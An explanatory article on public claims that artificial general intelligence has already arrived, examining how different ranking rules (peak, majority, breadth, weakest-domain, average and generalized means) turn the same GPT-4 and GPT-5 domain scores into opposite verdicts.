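# Public claims that AGI has already arrived, and the ranking rules behind them

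## The claims that AGI has arrived, and how to find the rule behind each

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with general intelligence at roughly human level. For two decades researchers used the term for a distant goal. Since October 2023 a number of scientists, executives and commentators have said that existing systems already meet it, and others have rejected each of these claims. The two sides often accept much of the same evidence. People who make the claim list the systems' errors, and people who deny it may call the systems astounding. They disagree about how to combine strengths and weaknesses into a verdict, and few of them state the rule they use.

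### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 nanotechnology conference paper that hardly anyone noticed. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in place of human intelligence in practically any operation.

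The phrase turned up again around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Peter Voss, another researcher in the same small circle, remembers choosing the term together with Goertzel and Legg, according to *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019). The two accounts also date the book differently (2005 and 2007).

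There is less doubt about why the term "AGI" was introduced. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and some researchers felt that their field was putting too much effort into machines that could master only one task. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes the term as an attempt to return to the original aim of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, found the term insulting because it implied that everyone else was doing trivial work.

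So "general" meant "not narrow" and did not specify how good a system had to be. Goertzel was uneasy with the word from the start, because every real system is better at some problems than at others. He later published a formal definition that separates how general an intelligence is from how strong it is. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate. In many later disputes, people confuse generality with strength.

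### Why there is no agreed test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge reading a typed conversation cannot reliably tell it from a person. This test at least has a clear pass mark, and machines have reached it, but the argument continues. The chatbot Eugene Goostman passed the test in a live competition in 2014, although Kahn points out that it had almost none of the other abilities of a human mind. In March 2025 researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Johnson reports on the university's website that this was much more often than they picked the actual humans.

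Other proposals name a single accomplishment. In the "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI differently, as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A kitchen robot without language could pass the coffee test, and a program that only designs drugs could in principle earn the $100 billion.

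The abilities that count toward AGI have also changed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell observes that the common definitions then dropped physical tasks, until AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

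In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris tried to be more systematic. It proposed a scale with six levels, running from "No AI" through "Emerging" and "Competent" to "Superhuman", and rated narrow and general systems separately on it. The team left open which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, and how to establish the human benchmark, all of which are needed to judge whether a system is AGI. Two of the missing settings recur in the dispute, the level (how well a system must do in an area) and the quota (in how many areas it must do so). Legg's own informal definition, an agent that can do the cognitive things "that people can typically do", has the same gap, and Kahn asks which things and which people it refers to.

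Some psychologists think there is no general intelligence to test. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that neither machines nor people have it, because different problems call for different abilities, and these can interfere with each other. Young children, for instance, learn fast but plan badly.

### Domains, profiles and jaggedness

Suppose an office manager marks a new clerk from 0 to 10 in four areas. The clerk gets 10 for translation, 10 for arithmetic, 1 for remembering yesterday's instructions and 2 for finding the right meeting room. Each area the manager marks separately is a domain, and the list of four marks is the clerk's capability profile. The profile is jagged, meaning it is very high in some domains and very low in others that people find easy.

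The manager needs more than the marks to decide whether to keep the clerk. A manager who needs a brilliant translator will keep the clerk, but one who cannot have anyone forgetting instructions will not. Somebody who averages the marks gets 5.75 and still has to decide whether that is enough. A ranking rule is any such way of turning a profile into one verdict. People who agree on every mark can disagree about the clerk because they use different rules.

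Clerks like this are rare, because people who do well on one kind of cognitive question tend to do well on others, although psychologists dispute why. An employer can therefore learn a good deal about a person from one hard exam. Mitchell warns against making the same inference about machines, because a program that matches a human's score on the bar exam may be unable to do what a human with that score could. A machine's impressive result in one domain is weaker evidence of its other abilities than the same result would be for a person.

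Current AI models are the standard example of a jagged profile. Kahn, summarizing a Google DeepMind paper of March 2026, writes that they may exceed most people in mathematics or factual recall but trail well behind average people in learning from experience, long-term memory or understanding social situations. In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said he did not know whether the newest models were AGI. He suggested the term "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but still unreliable enough to need a human expert beside them (quoted in Willison, 2025).

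### The declarations in order of date

- October 2023: Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay by a Google vice president and a Stanford computer scientist, on ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude.
- February 2024: Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had become its rival, on GPT-4, in a lawsuit against the company.
- December 2024: Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, on the company's model o1, in a post reported by Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They’ve “Already Achieved AGI”*.
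- April 2025: the economist Tyler Cowen, on OpenAI's o3, in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025).
- February 2026: Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature by four San Diego academics, on current large language models.
- March 2026: Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on AI agents of the OpenClaw type, in a podcast interview.
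- 3 September 2026: Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, on GPT-6 Astra, at a press briefing covered by Fried (2026), in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.
- 6 September 2026: Huang again, on GPT-6 Astra, in a post on X that Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes.

Some well-known statements stop short of declaring that AGI has arrived. Microsoft researchers wrote in March 2023 that GPT-4 could pass for an early and "still incomplete" version of AGI. That September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that AGI "has been achieved internally" and took it back within hours. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, recalls the episode in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), which he wrote a week after Agüera y Arcas and Norvig published their essay. A podcast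 episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), attacked the same essay on 23 October. Later declarations have also drawn rebuttals.

The claimed arrival dates conflict. If the chatbots of 2023 were AGI, then Astra cannot mark the arrival of AGI three years later, as Brockman suggested it might. The systems improved a great deal in between, so the speakers must have used different thresholds for AGI.

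Several of the people making these claims also had something to gain. OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft covered its models up to AGI but excluded AGI itself, so Musk's description of GPT-4 had legal consequences. Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and Marcus publicly asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Such an interest can explain when someone makes a claim, but it doesn't show what they mean by AGI or that the claim is wrong.

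### Four questions to ask of a statement

Anyone who sincerely calls a system AGI has applied some ranking rule, even if they didn't notice. Their statement usually contains traces of the rule, and four questions help to find them: which successes does the speaker cite, which failures do they excuse, who do they compare the system with, and what result would change their mind?

The successes a speaker cites show which domains they have in mind and what level of performance impresses them. The weaknesses they excuse are often more informative because they show where a low score doesn't disqualify a system, which a list of successes can't show. The comparison matters too, since "better than humans" could mean better than a typical adult, a leading expert or all experts combined. A speaker who names a result that would count against the claim has committed to a rule in advance. Otherwise, they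 can adjust the rule to fit whatever the next system does.

Cowen's case makes a good exercise because he wrote a second short post on the subject, Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025). He cites o3's good answers to hard, open questions, such as why early works by the painter David Burliuk cost more than late ones, and compares it with human experts, including a man at the center of the Burliuk market. He grants that o3 makes mistakes and that people can make it fail with questions that are simple for humans. He dismisses benchmarks, says of AGI "I know it when I see it", and names no result that would change his mind. He does not mind if others decline to call o3 AGI. We can infer from the posts that Cowen does not judge a system by its worst domain, because he has looked at failures on easy questions and kept his verdict.

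The same questions work equally well on a denial that AGI has arrived, where one looks for the failures the critic cites and the successes the critic sets aside. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg after Astra's release that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", though he also called the models astounding. The failure he cited was small, and it is weak evidence about Astra because it involved an earlier model, GPT-5.6, which moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify only after he had "babysat" it for three hours. Halperin was judging by the standard of a well-educated adult, which Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage had turned into a list of ten accomplishments. By Roytburg's account, the list includes mastering a new video game within hours, which many adults can do, and writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few can.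 Asking who the human is shows that the standard varies from item to item, which the phrase "well-educated adult" hides.

### Where the questions give out

The evidence a speaker cites may not be the speaker's criterion. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang how far away an AI system was that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied that AGI had been achieved, and imagined an agent that makes a briefly popular app. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that the definition was Fridman's, and that he introduced it as perhaps ridiculous. Six months later Roytburg wrote that Huang had defined the word this way himself, and that Huang's post about Astra no longer mentioned the benchmark. The transcript supports only the weaker claim that Huang answered a question using Fridman's definition, whereas a reader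 of Roytburg's article would think that Huang once had a rule and dropped it.

A rebuttal can also confuse evidence for AGI with a definition of it. According to Johnson, Chen and his co-authors reject a single definitive test and weigh increasingly demanding tiers of evidence, from ordinary conversation to olympiad medals and beyond. A reply published by Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. This objection would be decisive against someone who defined AGI as a set of high scores, but it is weaker against someone who treats the scores as evidence, because evidence only has to make a conclusion more likely. In that case, a critic has to argue that the scores are poor evidence, which takes more work.

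Short posts raise another problem, because a claim that one system is AGI fits every rule under which that system passes. Cowen's remarks exclude judging a system by its worst domain, but they still fit a rule that requires modest competence nearly everywhere, a rule that requires beating most people in most domains, and a rule that rewards a few outstanding performances. He says that o3 beats humans "pretty much across the board", which favors the first two, but his examples are all of expert-level analysis, which suits the third. A reader would need his verdict on a system that passes under one rule and fails under another to tell these rules apart, such as a machine that is brilliant at mathematics but can do little else, and most speakers never discuss such a case.

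Some speakers may hold no rule. At the Astra briefing, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether this model qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that the term has become marketing. That may be too quick, since people use many words consistently without being able to define them, and someone's verdicts on many systems could reveal an unstated rule. But Brockman's remarks concern only one model, which is too little to infer a rule from. Huang's rule is even harder to identify. In August 2026, between his two declarations, he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's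 *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. General intelligence limited to certain tasks is close to a contradiction, so any precise rule based on that remark would be more the interpreter's than Huang's.

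## One set of test scores under different ranking rules

Most public claims and denials about AGI come without a capability profile, so it is hard to tell whether two speakers disagree about a system's abilities or only about the rule. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives full profiles for two models, GPT-4 and GPT-5. When different rules are applied to the same scores, GPT-5 is AGI under some and not under others. In one case, a one-point correction reverses the answer.

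### Rules that count domains, and a rule that averages

Suppose a test covers n domains and each gets a score from 0 to 100. A counting rule sets a level b and a quota q. Under this rule, a system is AGI if it scores at least b in at least q of the n domains. In other words, the system passes if its qth-highest score is at least b, whatever its other scores are.

Four common rules are settings of b and q:

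- The peak rule has a small q and a very high b, for example two domains out of ten at an outstanding level.
- The majority rule has a q just above half of n, and b is the score of the median person.
- The breadth rule has a q close to n and a modest b.
- The weakest-domain rule has q equal to n, so the lowest score decides.

The office clerk with marks of 10, 10, 2 and 1 passes a peak rule that requires two tens. A majority rule requires three of the four marks to reach a set level, so the clerk passes only if that level is 2 or lower.

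If the breadth rule and the weakest-domain rule both require the same modest level in ten domains, and the breadth rule allows one exception, then GPT-5 passes the breadth rule but fails the weakest-domain rule because it falls short in one domain.

Under the average rule, a system is AGI if the mean of its scores reaches some threshold t. A gain in one domain can make up for a loss in another, whereas under a counting rule, further gains in a domain that has already cleared the level make up for nothing elsewhere. No choice of level b and quota q makes a counting rule match the average rule. With two domains and a threshold of 50, the profiles (100, 0) and (50, 50) pass, and (60, 30) fails with an average of 45. A counting rule with a quota of one passes (50, 50) only if b is 50 or less, but then it also passes (60, 30). With a quota of two, it passes (100, 0) only if b is zero, and then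 every profile passes.

### Ten domains from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human mental abilities, which psychologists built by examining which results tend to go together in about a century of test data. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Most of the major intelligence tests now follow it. The team turned ten broad abilities into ten domains and left out physical skills.

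Each domain is worth ten percentage points of a total "AGI Score", and the team divided those points among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for instance, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), understanding what other people believe (2), planning (1) and working out an unstated rule from feedback (1). Many of the tasks are easy for people. One hearing task is to decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, and one memory task is to recall the name of someone met yesterday. The team also included a question about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place, to catch models that invent facts.

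The paper describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and a grader judges by hand whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. A good result on a particular dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient. Grading this way gives some protection against companies that train their models on test questions, but it also means two graders can arrive at different scores, which the team accepts.

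On a scale where 100 is full marks in a domain, the two profiles are as follows.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
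| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 27 | 57 |

An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58% because its summary table listed working memory at 50. The four working memory subscores (2, 0, 1 and 1 points) add up to 4 points, not 5, which is consistent with a working memory score of 40 and a total of 57%.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 have long been superseded, but in August 2026 they were still the only models listed on the project's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues still used GPT-5's scores to represent frontier models in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, dated September 2026. The argument over GPT-6 Astra that month does not seem to have produced an AGI Score either. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester complains that Marcus, a co-author of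 the definition, argued from his separate list of ten accomplishments instead.

Newer models have ratings on other scales. The research organization Epoch AI rates GPT-4 at 126, Gemini 3 Pro at 153 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162. These figures show progress, but each is a single number without a profile, so the counting rules can't be applied to them. The rest of this section therefore shows how the rules work on two old profiles, and a current model could well get different verdicts.

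### The verdict under each rule

Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss counting rules, so the next table uses reconstructed quotas of two domains for the peak rule, six for the majority rule and nine for the breadth rule. For the average rule, the level is the threshold t. Each cell lists the models that pass.

| Rule | Level 30 | Level 50 | Level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (2 of 10 domains) | both | both | GPT-5 |
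| Majority (6 of 10) | GPT-5 | neither | neither |
| Breadth (9 of 10) | GPT-5 | neither | neither |
| Weakest domain (10 of 10) | neither | neither | neither |
| Average | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | neither |

Each rule only makes sense with some of these levels. A peak rule suits a level of 100, and GPT-5 passes because it reaches 100 in mathematics and in reading and writing. A breadth rule suits a modest level such as 30. GPT-5 passes that too, but narrowly, because it reaches 30 in exactly the nine domains required and its speed score is exactly 30. If the level were 40, GPT-5 would reach it in only eight domains and fail.

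The majority rule at level 50 requires a score of at least 50 in six domains, and GPT-5 has that in five. In an early version of the scores, working memory was the sixth, at 50, so GPT-5 would have been AGI under this rule until an addition error in the subscores was corrected. The correction lowered the average only from 58 to 57. All counting rules have this weakness, since a tiny change near the level can reverse the verdict while a large change elsewhere has no effect.

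Two of these rules fit the scale badly. "Beating most people" refers to the median person, but a score of 50 on this scale means half of the available points. The paper reports results for two models but not for a sample of people, so 50 is only a stand-in for the median. The peak rule fits badly because the scale stops at 100, which corresponds to a highly proficient, well-educated person. The mathematics domain runs from arithmetic to calculus, so a system that proves new theorems would get the same 100 as one that reliably does calculus homework, even though that difference matters to people who use the peak rule.

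GPT-4 passes only where two domains are enough and the level is 50 or lower. A rule that lenient can hardly be called a peak rule. The 2023 claims that GPT-4 and its contemporaries were AGI therefore depend on either different domains or a lower level than any in the table.

### Why a score of 100% is a weakest-domain verdict

In the definition, an AGI Score of 100% "signifies AGI". The score is an average, but no domain can score above 100, so an average of 100 requires 100 in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues thus judge whether a system is AGI by a weakest-domain rule at the highest possible level, and measure progress toward AGI by an average rule. They don't describe their method this way, but this reading follows from the arithmetic and fits their comparison of a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components.

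The two rules are linked because a system's average limits how low its worst domain score can be. With ten domains, a system whose average is t must score at least 100 − 10 × (100 − t) in its worst domain. An average of 95 therefore guarantees at least 50 in every domain, but an average of 90 guarantees no minimum above zero, because nine perfect scores and one zero also average 90. The team warns about this case, noting that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia" that severely limits it, so it recommends publishing the profile of domain scores along with the total.

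Measured progress depends on the rule used. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an essay whose first author also worked on the definition, says in its subtitle that "we're already halfway to AGI". GPT-5 is a little past halfway on the average across domains, up from about a quarter for GPT-4. Both models score zero in their worst domain, so a rule based on that score shows no progress between 2023 and 2025.

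In an essay with Hiscott, Khoja predicts a 50% chance that an AI will reach an AGI Score of at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system that averages 95 could not have GPT-5's zero in memory storage, but it could have half marks there and full marks in everything else. That system would still fall short of the paper's definition of AGI, so citing the forecast as a date for AGI would mean using a different rule.

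### What counts as a domain

All of these verdicts also depend on the list of domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades rival definitions of AGI, credits this one with a list that its proponents did not invent and cannot revise at will. It objects that the team still chooses, among other things, how to weight each domain, how to adapt human tests for machines, what conditions to set for memory tests and how to combine the scores. It also objects that a test that measures working memory in people may measure something else in a machine. Standardized procedures make a machine's score repeatable without establishing what it means.

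The second, more fundamental objection is that psychologists separate these ten abilities because of how scores vary among people, and machines' abilities may not divide the same way. The team concedes part of the first objection by calling its equal weights one of many possible configurations.

Whether GPT-5 passes a breadth rule can depend on how finely its abilities are divided. The paper splits its ten domains into 47 narrower abilities, and GPT-5 scores zero on 18 of them. Its 60 in auditory processing, for example, comes entirely from transcribing speech and from the quality of its voice, and it gets nothing for telling sounds apart, rhythm or musical judgment. With a passing score of 30, GPT-5 passes in nine of the ten domains but in only 28 of the 47 narrower abilities, or about 60%. It would therefore meet a rule requiring passes in nine-tenths of the domains but fail the same rule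 applied to the narrower abilities. The results differ because averaging within a domain lets strong abilities make up for weak ones.

Removing a domain can have just as large an effect. Without long-term memory storage, GPT-5's lowest score is 30, so it passes the weakest-domain rule if the threshold is 30. Jolakoski and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they calculated a single figure for machine ability relative to a human baseline. They grouped eight of the domains under two broad human abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, and left out sight and hearing. GPT-5 scored 0.54 of the baseline. Including sight and hearing changed this by at most 0.03, but dropping the two long-term memory domains raised it to 0.72. They present the figure as a setting for their model, not as a validated comparison of human and machine intelligence.

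The result therefore depends heavily on the zero for memory storage, which in turn depends on the test conditions. In 2025, people who used these models worked around the lack of memory by pasting long documents or notes into the conversation, or by connecting the model to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and do not count them as memory. They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails on work that takes weeks.

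This is a reasonable description of the tested systems, but it does not clearly separate abilities from workarounds. GPT-5 took the tests in its "Auto" mode, in which it can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Writing out steps also uses a strength in producing text to make up for a weakness in reasoning, yet it was scored as reasoning. People also rely on aids outside their heads, such as diaries, and a grader who allowed notes might have given GPT-5 some points for memory storage. Three points out of ten would have changed its verdict under the weakest-domain rule at level 30.

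### A sliding scale from the average to the minimum

The average rule and the weakest-domain rule are two ends of one mathematical family. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses this family to examine how GPT-5's score changes as the rule gets stricter. Fourati objects that an average lets excellent mathematics offset a complete lack of memory. The paper argues that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability in every essential domain, because human abilities depend on each other and complex systems tend to fail at their weakest part.

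The tool is the generalized mean. Raise each score to the power p, average the results, and then take the p-th root:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores weigh more heavily. At p = 0, where the formula needs a limit, it becomes the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Two domains with scores of 90 and 10 have a generalized mean of 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 and 18 at p = −1. As p grows very large, beyond the range Fourati uses, the result approaches the highest score, which is a peak rule with a quota of one. No value of p produces the breadth or majority rule, because those rules depend on a count.

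Fourati applied the formula to the early version of the two profiles. GPT-5 gets 58 at p = 1, 50 at p = 0.5, 16 at p = 0, and 0 at both p = −0.5 and p = −1. GPT-4 gets 27 at p = 1 and has already dropped to 0 at p = 0. To get one number that does not depend on a particular p, Fourati averaged M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This integrated score is 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

The 16 needs a closer look. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, and a product with a zero in it is zero, so the geometric mean ought to be 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing any score below a small floor with the floor itself, which is set at 10⁻⁶. With the scores written as fractions of 1, the other nine multiply to about 0.0091. Multiplying by 10⁻⁶ and taking the tenth root gives 0.157, or 16%. (The paper gives its scores on a scale from 0 to 100, but with the same floor on that scale the answer would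 be about 10.)

Here is what the same profile gives at p = 0 with other floors.

| Value used in place of the zero | GPT-5 at p = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 (no replacement) | 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ (Fourati's choice) | 16 |
| 10⁻² | 39 |
| 0.05 | 46 |

These rows all use the same GPT-5 scores. Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. Each domain score comes in steps of a tenth, so a true ability of a few percent could easily show up as zero. On that reading, the floor should be closer to 0.05 than to a millionth. The 16 mostly reflects the choice of floor and should not be quoted as a measurement of GPT-5.

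The integrated score is less sensitive to how zeros are handled, but it still changes. GPT-5's is about 22 with true zeros, 24 with Fourati's floor and 36 with a floor of 10⁻². GPT-4's stays at 7 with true zeros. Under all of these choices, GPT-5 leads GPT-4 but does much worse once strengths may no longer fully offset weaknesses. The size of that drop depends partly on the convention used for zeros.

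Fourati also simulates a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 for memory storage. Its average rises by three points, to 61, but its geometric mean jumps to about 55. Fourati takes such gains to suggest that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can bring disproportionate benefits. That may be true of real systems, since a model that remembers its user's corrections is a different product from one that doesn't. But the simulation can't show this, because the jump occurs only because the new memory score, 0.3 as a fraction, is 300,000 times the floor.

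Merging two domains has the same effect. According to Jolakoski and colleagues, older versions of the human model combined the storage and retrieval of long-term memories in one factor. If a grader did the same and gave the merged domain the average of the two scores, 20, the geometric mean would again be about 55, even though GPT-5's memory had not changed. Rules that penalize low scores heavily are also the most sensitive to how finely the domains are divided.

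As outside support, Fourati notes that the integrated scores are close to results on hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 solved about 10% and 18% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 got about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because the makers of a benchmark decide how hard it is, and 18% on one test and 24 on another are not in the same units. In a second exercise, Fourati uses 17 benchmarks on which GPT-5.1 scores from 1% to 94%, so some benchmark will match almost any summary number.

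The second exercise uses data from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro and compares the model with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests include science questions, programming, charts, videos and long documents. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest integrated score (67) and the highest average (about 72), and it leads on 16 of the 17 benchmarks, so almost any ranking rule would put it first.

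Lower in the ranking, the order depends on the rule. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5), but Claude has a higher geometric mean (42.3 against 39.7) and a much higher harmonic mean (16.8 against 10.8). None of the scores is zero, so the floor has no effect. Most of the reversal comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Part of it comes from a set of very hard math contest problems, where GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%.

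The contest problems show why anyone applying a strict rule first needs to know what the scores mean. A zero for remembering yesterday's conversation is a glaring weakness by human standards, but a score near 1% on problems that most educated adults presumably could not solve is not. The harmonic mean lowers the overall score just as severely for both. A weakest-domain rule needs domains in which a low score means worse performance than a person's. The human model has such domains, whatever its other faults, but a list of benchmarks chosen for their difficulty does not.

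### When the rules agree

If a system has the same score in every domain, its average, its lowest score and every generalized mean are equal. At any given threshold, it passes in either every domain or none. All the rules therefore give the same result if they use the same threshold. The dispute over AGI would be much smaller if machines scored equally in every domain.

The rules can also agree on which of two systems is better while disagreeing on whether either is AGI. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no rule discussed here ranks GPT-4 higher, though the two tie under the weakest-domain rule. If domain scores rise and fall together from one model to the next, which would have to be checked against data, every reasonable rule ranks the models in much the same order.

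*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyses language models' benchmark scores with a method that psychologists use on human test results. In people, a single common factor, which reflects the tendency to do well or badly across the board, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among these 19, one common factor accounted for 90% of the variation.

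Some of this is due to the passage of time, because developers build each model to improve on the last and newer models tend to do better at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the common factor still accounted for 77%, more than is typical for people.

The "fall" in the title is a decline in the common factor's share across three periods, measured on four of the benchmarks. The share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% for models from September 2024 on, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the decline as growing specialization. The scores also show signs of two groups of skills beneath the common factor, one with contest mathematics and hard science and the other with school arithmetic and programming.

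The evidence for the decline is thin. The last period contains four models, which Krakauer warns is too few for a firm statistical conclusion. Noise could also explain the decline, because the newest models were near the top of several of these benchmarks, and when all models score about 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise. When Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release, the common factor never fell below 90% on the same four tests.

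Even a very strong common factor would not establish whether a model is AGI. If three models scored 90, 80 and 70 in mathematics and 20, 10 and 0 in memory, their scores would be perfectly correlated, yet each model would have a jagged profile. The correlation measures how scores vary between models, so it can't rule out large gaps between one model's abilities. Krakauer's core benchmarks are also all text-based, and none tests whether a model can remember something from one day to the next, an ability on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

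## The 2023 claim that breadth makes a system AGI

GPT-4 does badly on the ten-domain scale, but it amazed some of its first testers. Researchers at Microsoft had six months with an unrestricted version, before OpenAI tuned it for public release. In March 2023 they published a 155-page paper called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". They had asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. WinBuzzer (2023) reports that they thought its solution ingenious and wondered whether they were seeing a new form of intelligence. Testers like such problems because the answer probably hasn't been published for a model to memorize.

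The paper's main claim was weaker than its title suggested. The researchers argued that GPT-4 and other new language models showed more general intelligence than earlier models, a comparison that requires no threshold for AGI. They did describe GPT-4 as "strikingly close to human-level performance", as quoted in Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*. But they presented the work as only an initial step toward more intelligent systems, according to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). Some critics still thought they were overreaching. Seven months later, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig linked to the Microsoft paper in the first sentence of their essay and made the stronger claim that AGI was already here.

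### The argument in five premises

The essay contains each of the following points, though setting them out as numbered premises is a reconstruction.

1. Narrow systems do one task or a preset list of tasks. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. Training one system on many tasks doesn't make it general, because engineers still choose the tasks.
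2. Language models are general in five ways. They cover any topic that people have written about online, they do many kinds of task, they handle images and sometimes sound or video as well as text (different "modalities"), they work in dozens of languages, and they take instructions.
3. Because they can learn a task from the prompt, their range extends from what was in the training data to anything a user can describe.
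4. They "perform competently" at nearly any information task that people can do, provided that someone can pose and answer it in words and measure the result.
5. Their flaws don't disqualify them, because fixing every flaw, including those that people have, would mean building a superintelligence.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conclude that the models have achieved generality, which they treat as the key property of AGI.

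The argument depends most on its third premise, that models can learn a task from a prompt. The size of the training data could explain the wide range of topics and languages, and the model could then be seen as a very large bundle of narrow skills. Learning from a prompt is harder to explain that way. One of the essay's examples is "equiantonyms", a made-up word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A model that is given this definition and answers "open" and "shut" has learned a task from one sentence.

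Companies rarely disclose their training data, so it is difficult to check how new such tasks are. In a post from the same autumn, Marcus argued that without knowing the data it is almost impossible to tell what a model understands, because the answer may already be in the data. Of the essay's examples, the one with an invented word gives some protection against this, more than the request for a poem about cats in the style of Hemingway.

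Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute raised a different objection to the second premise. In *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Bender points out that answering questions, telling stories, summarizing and doing customer support are all the same task for a language model, which takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The tasks the essay counts separately would then be a single task.

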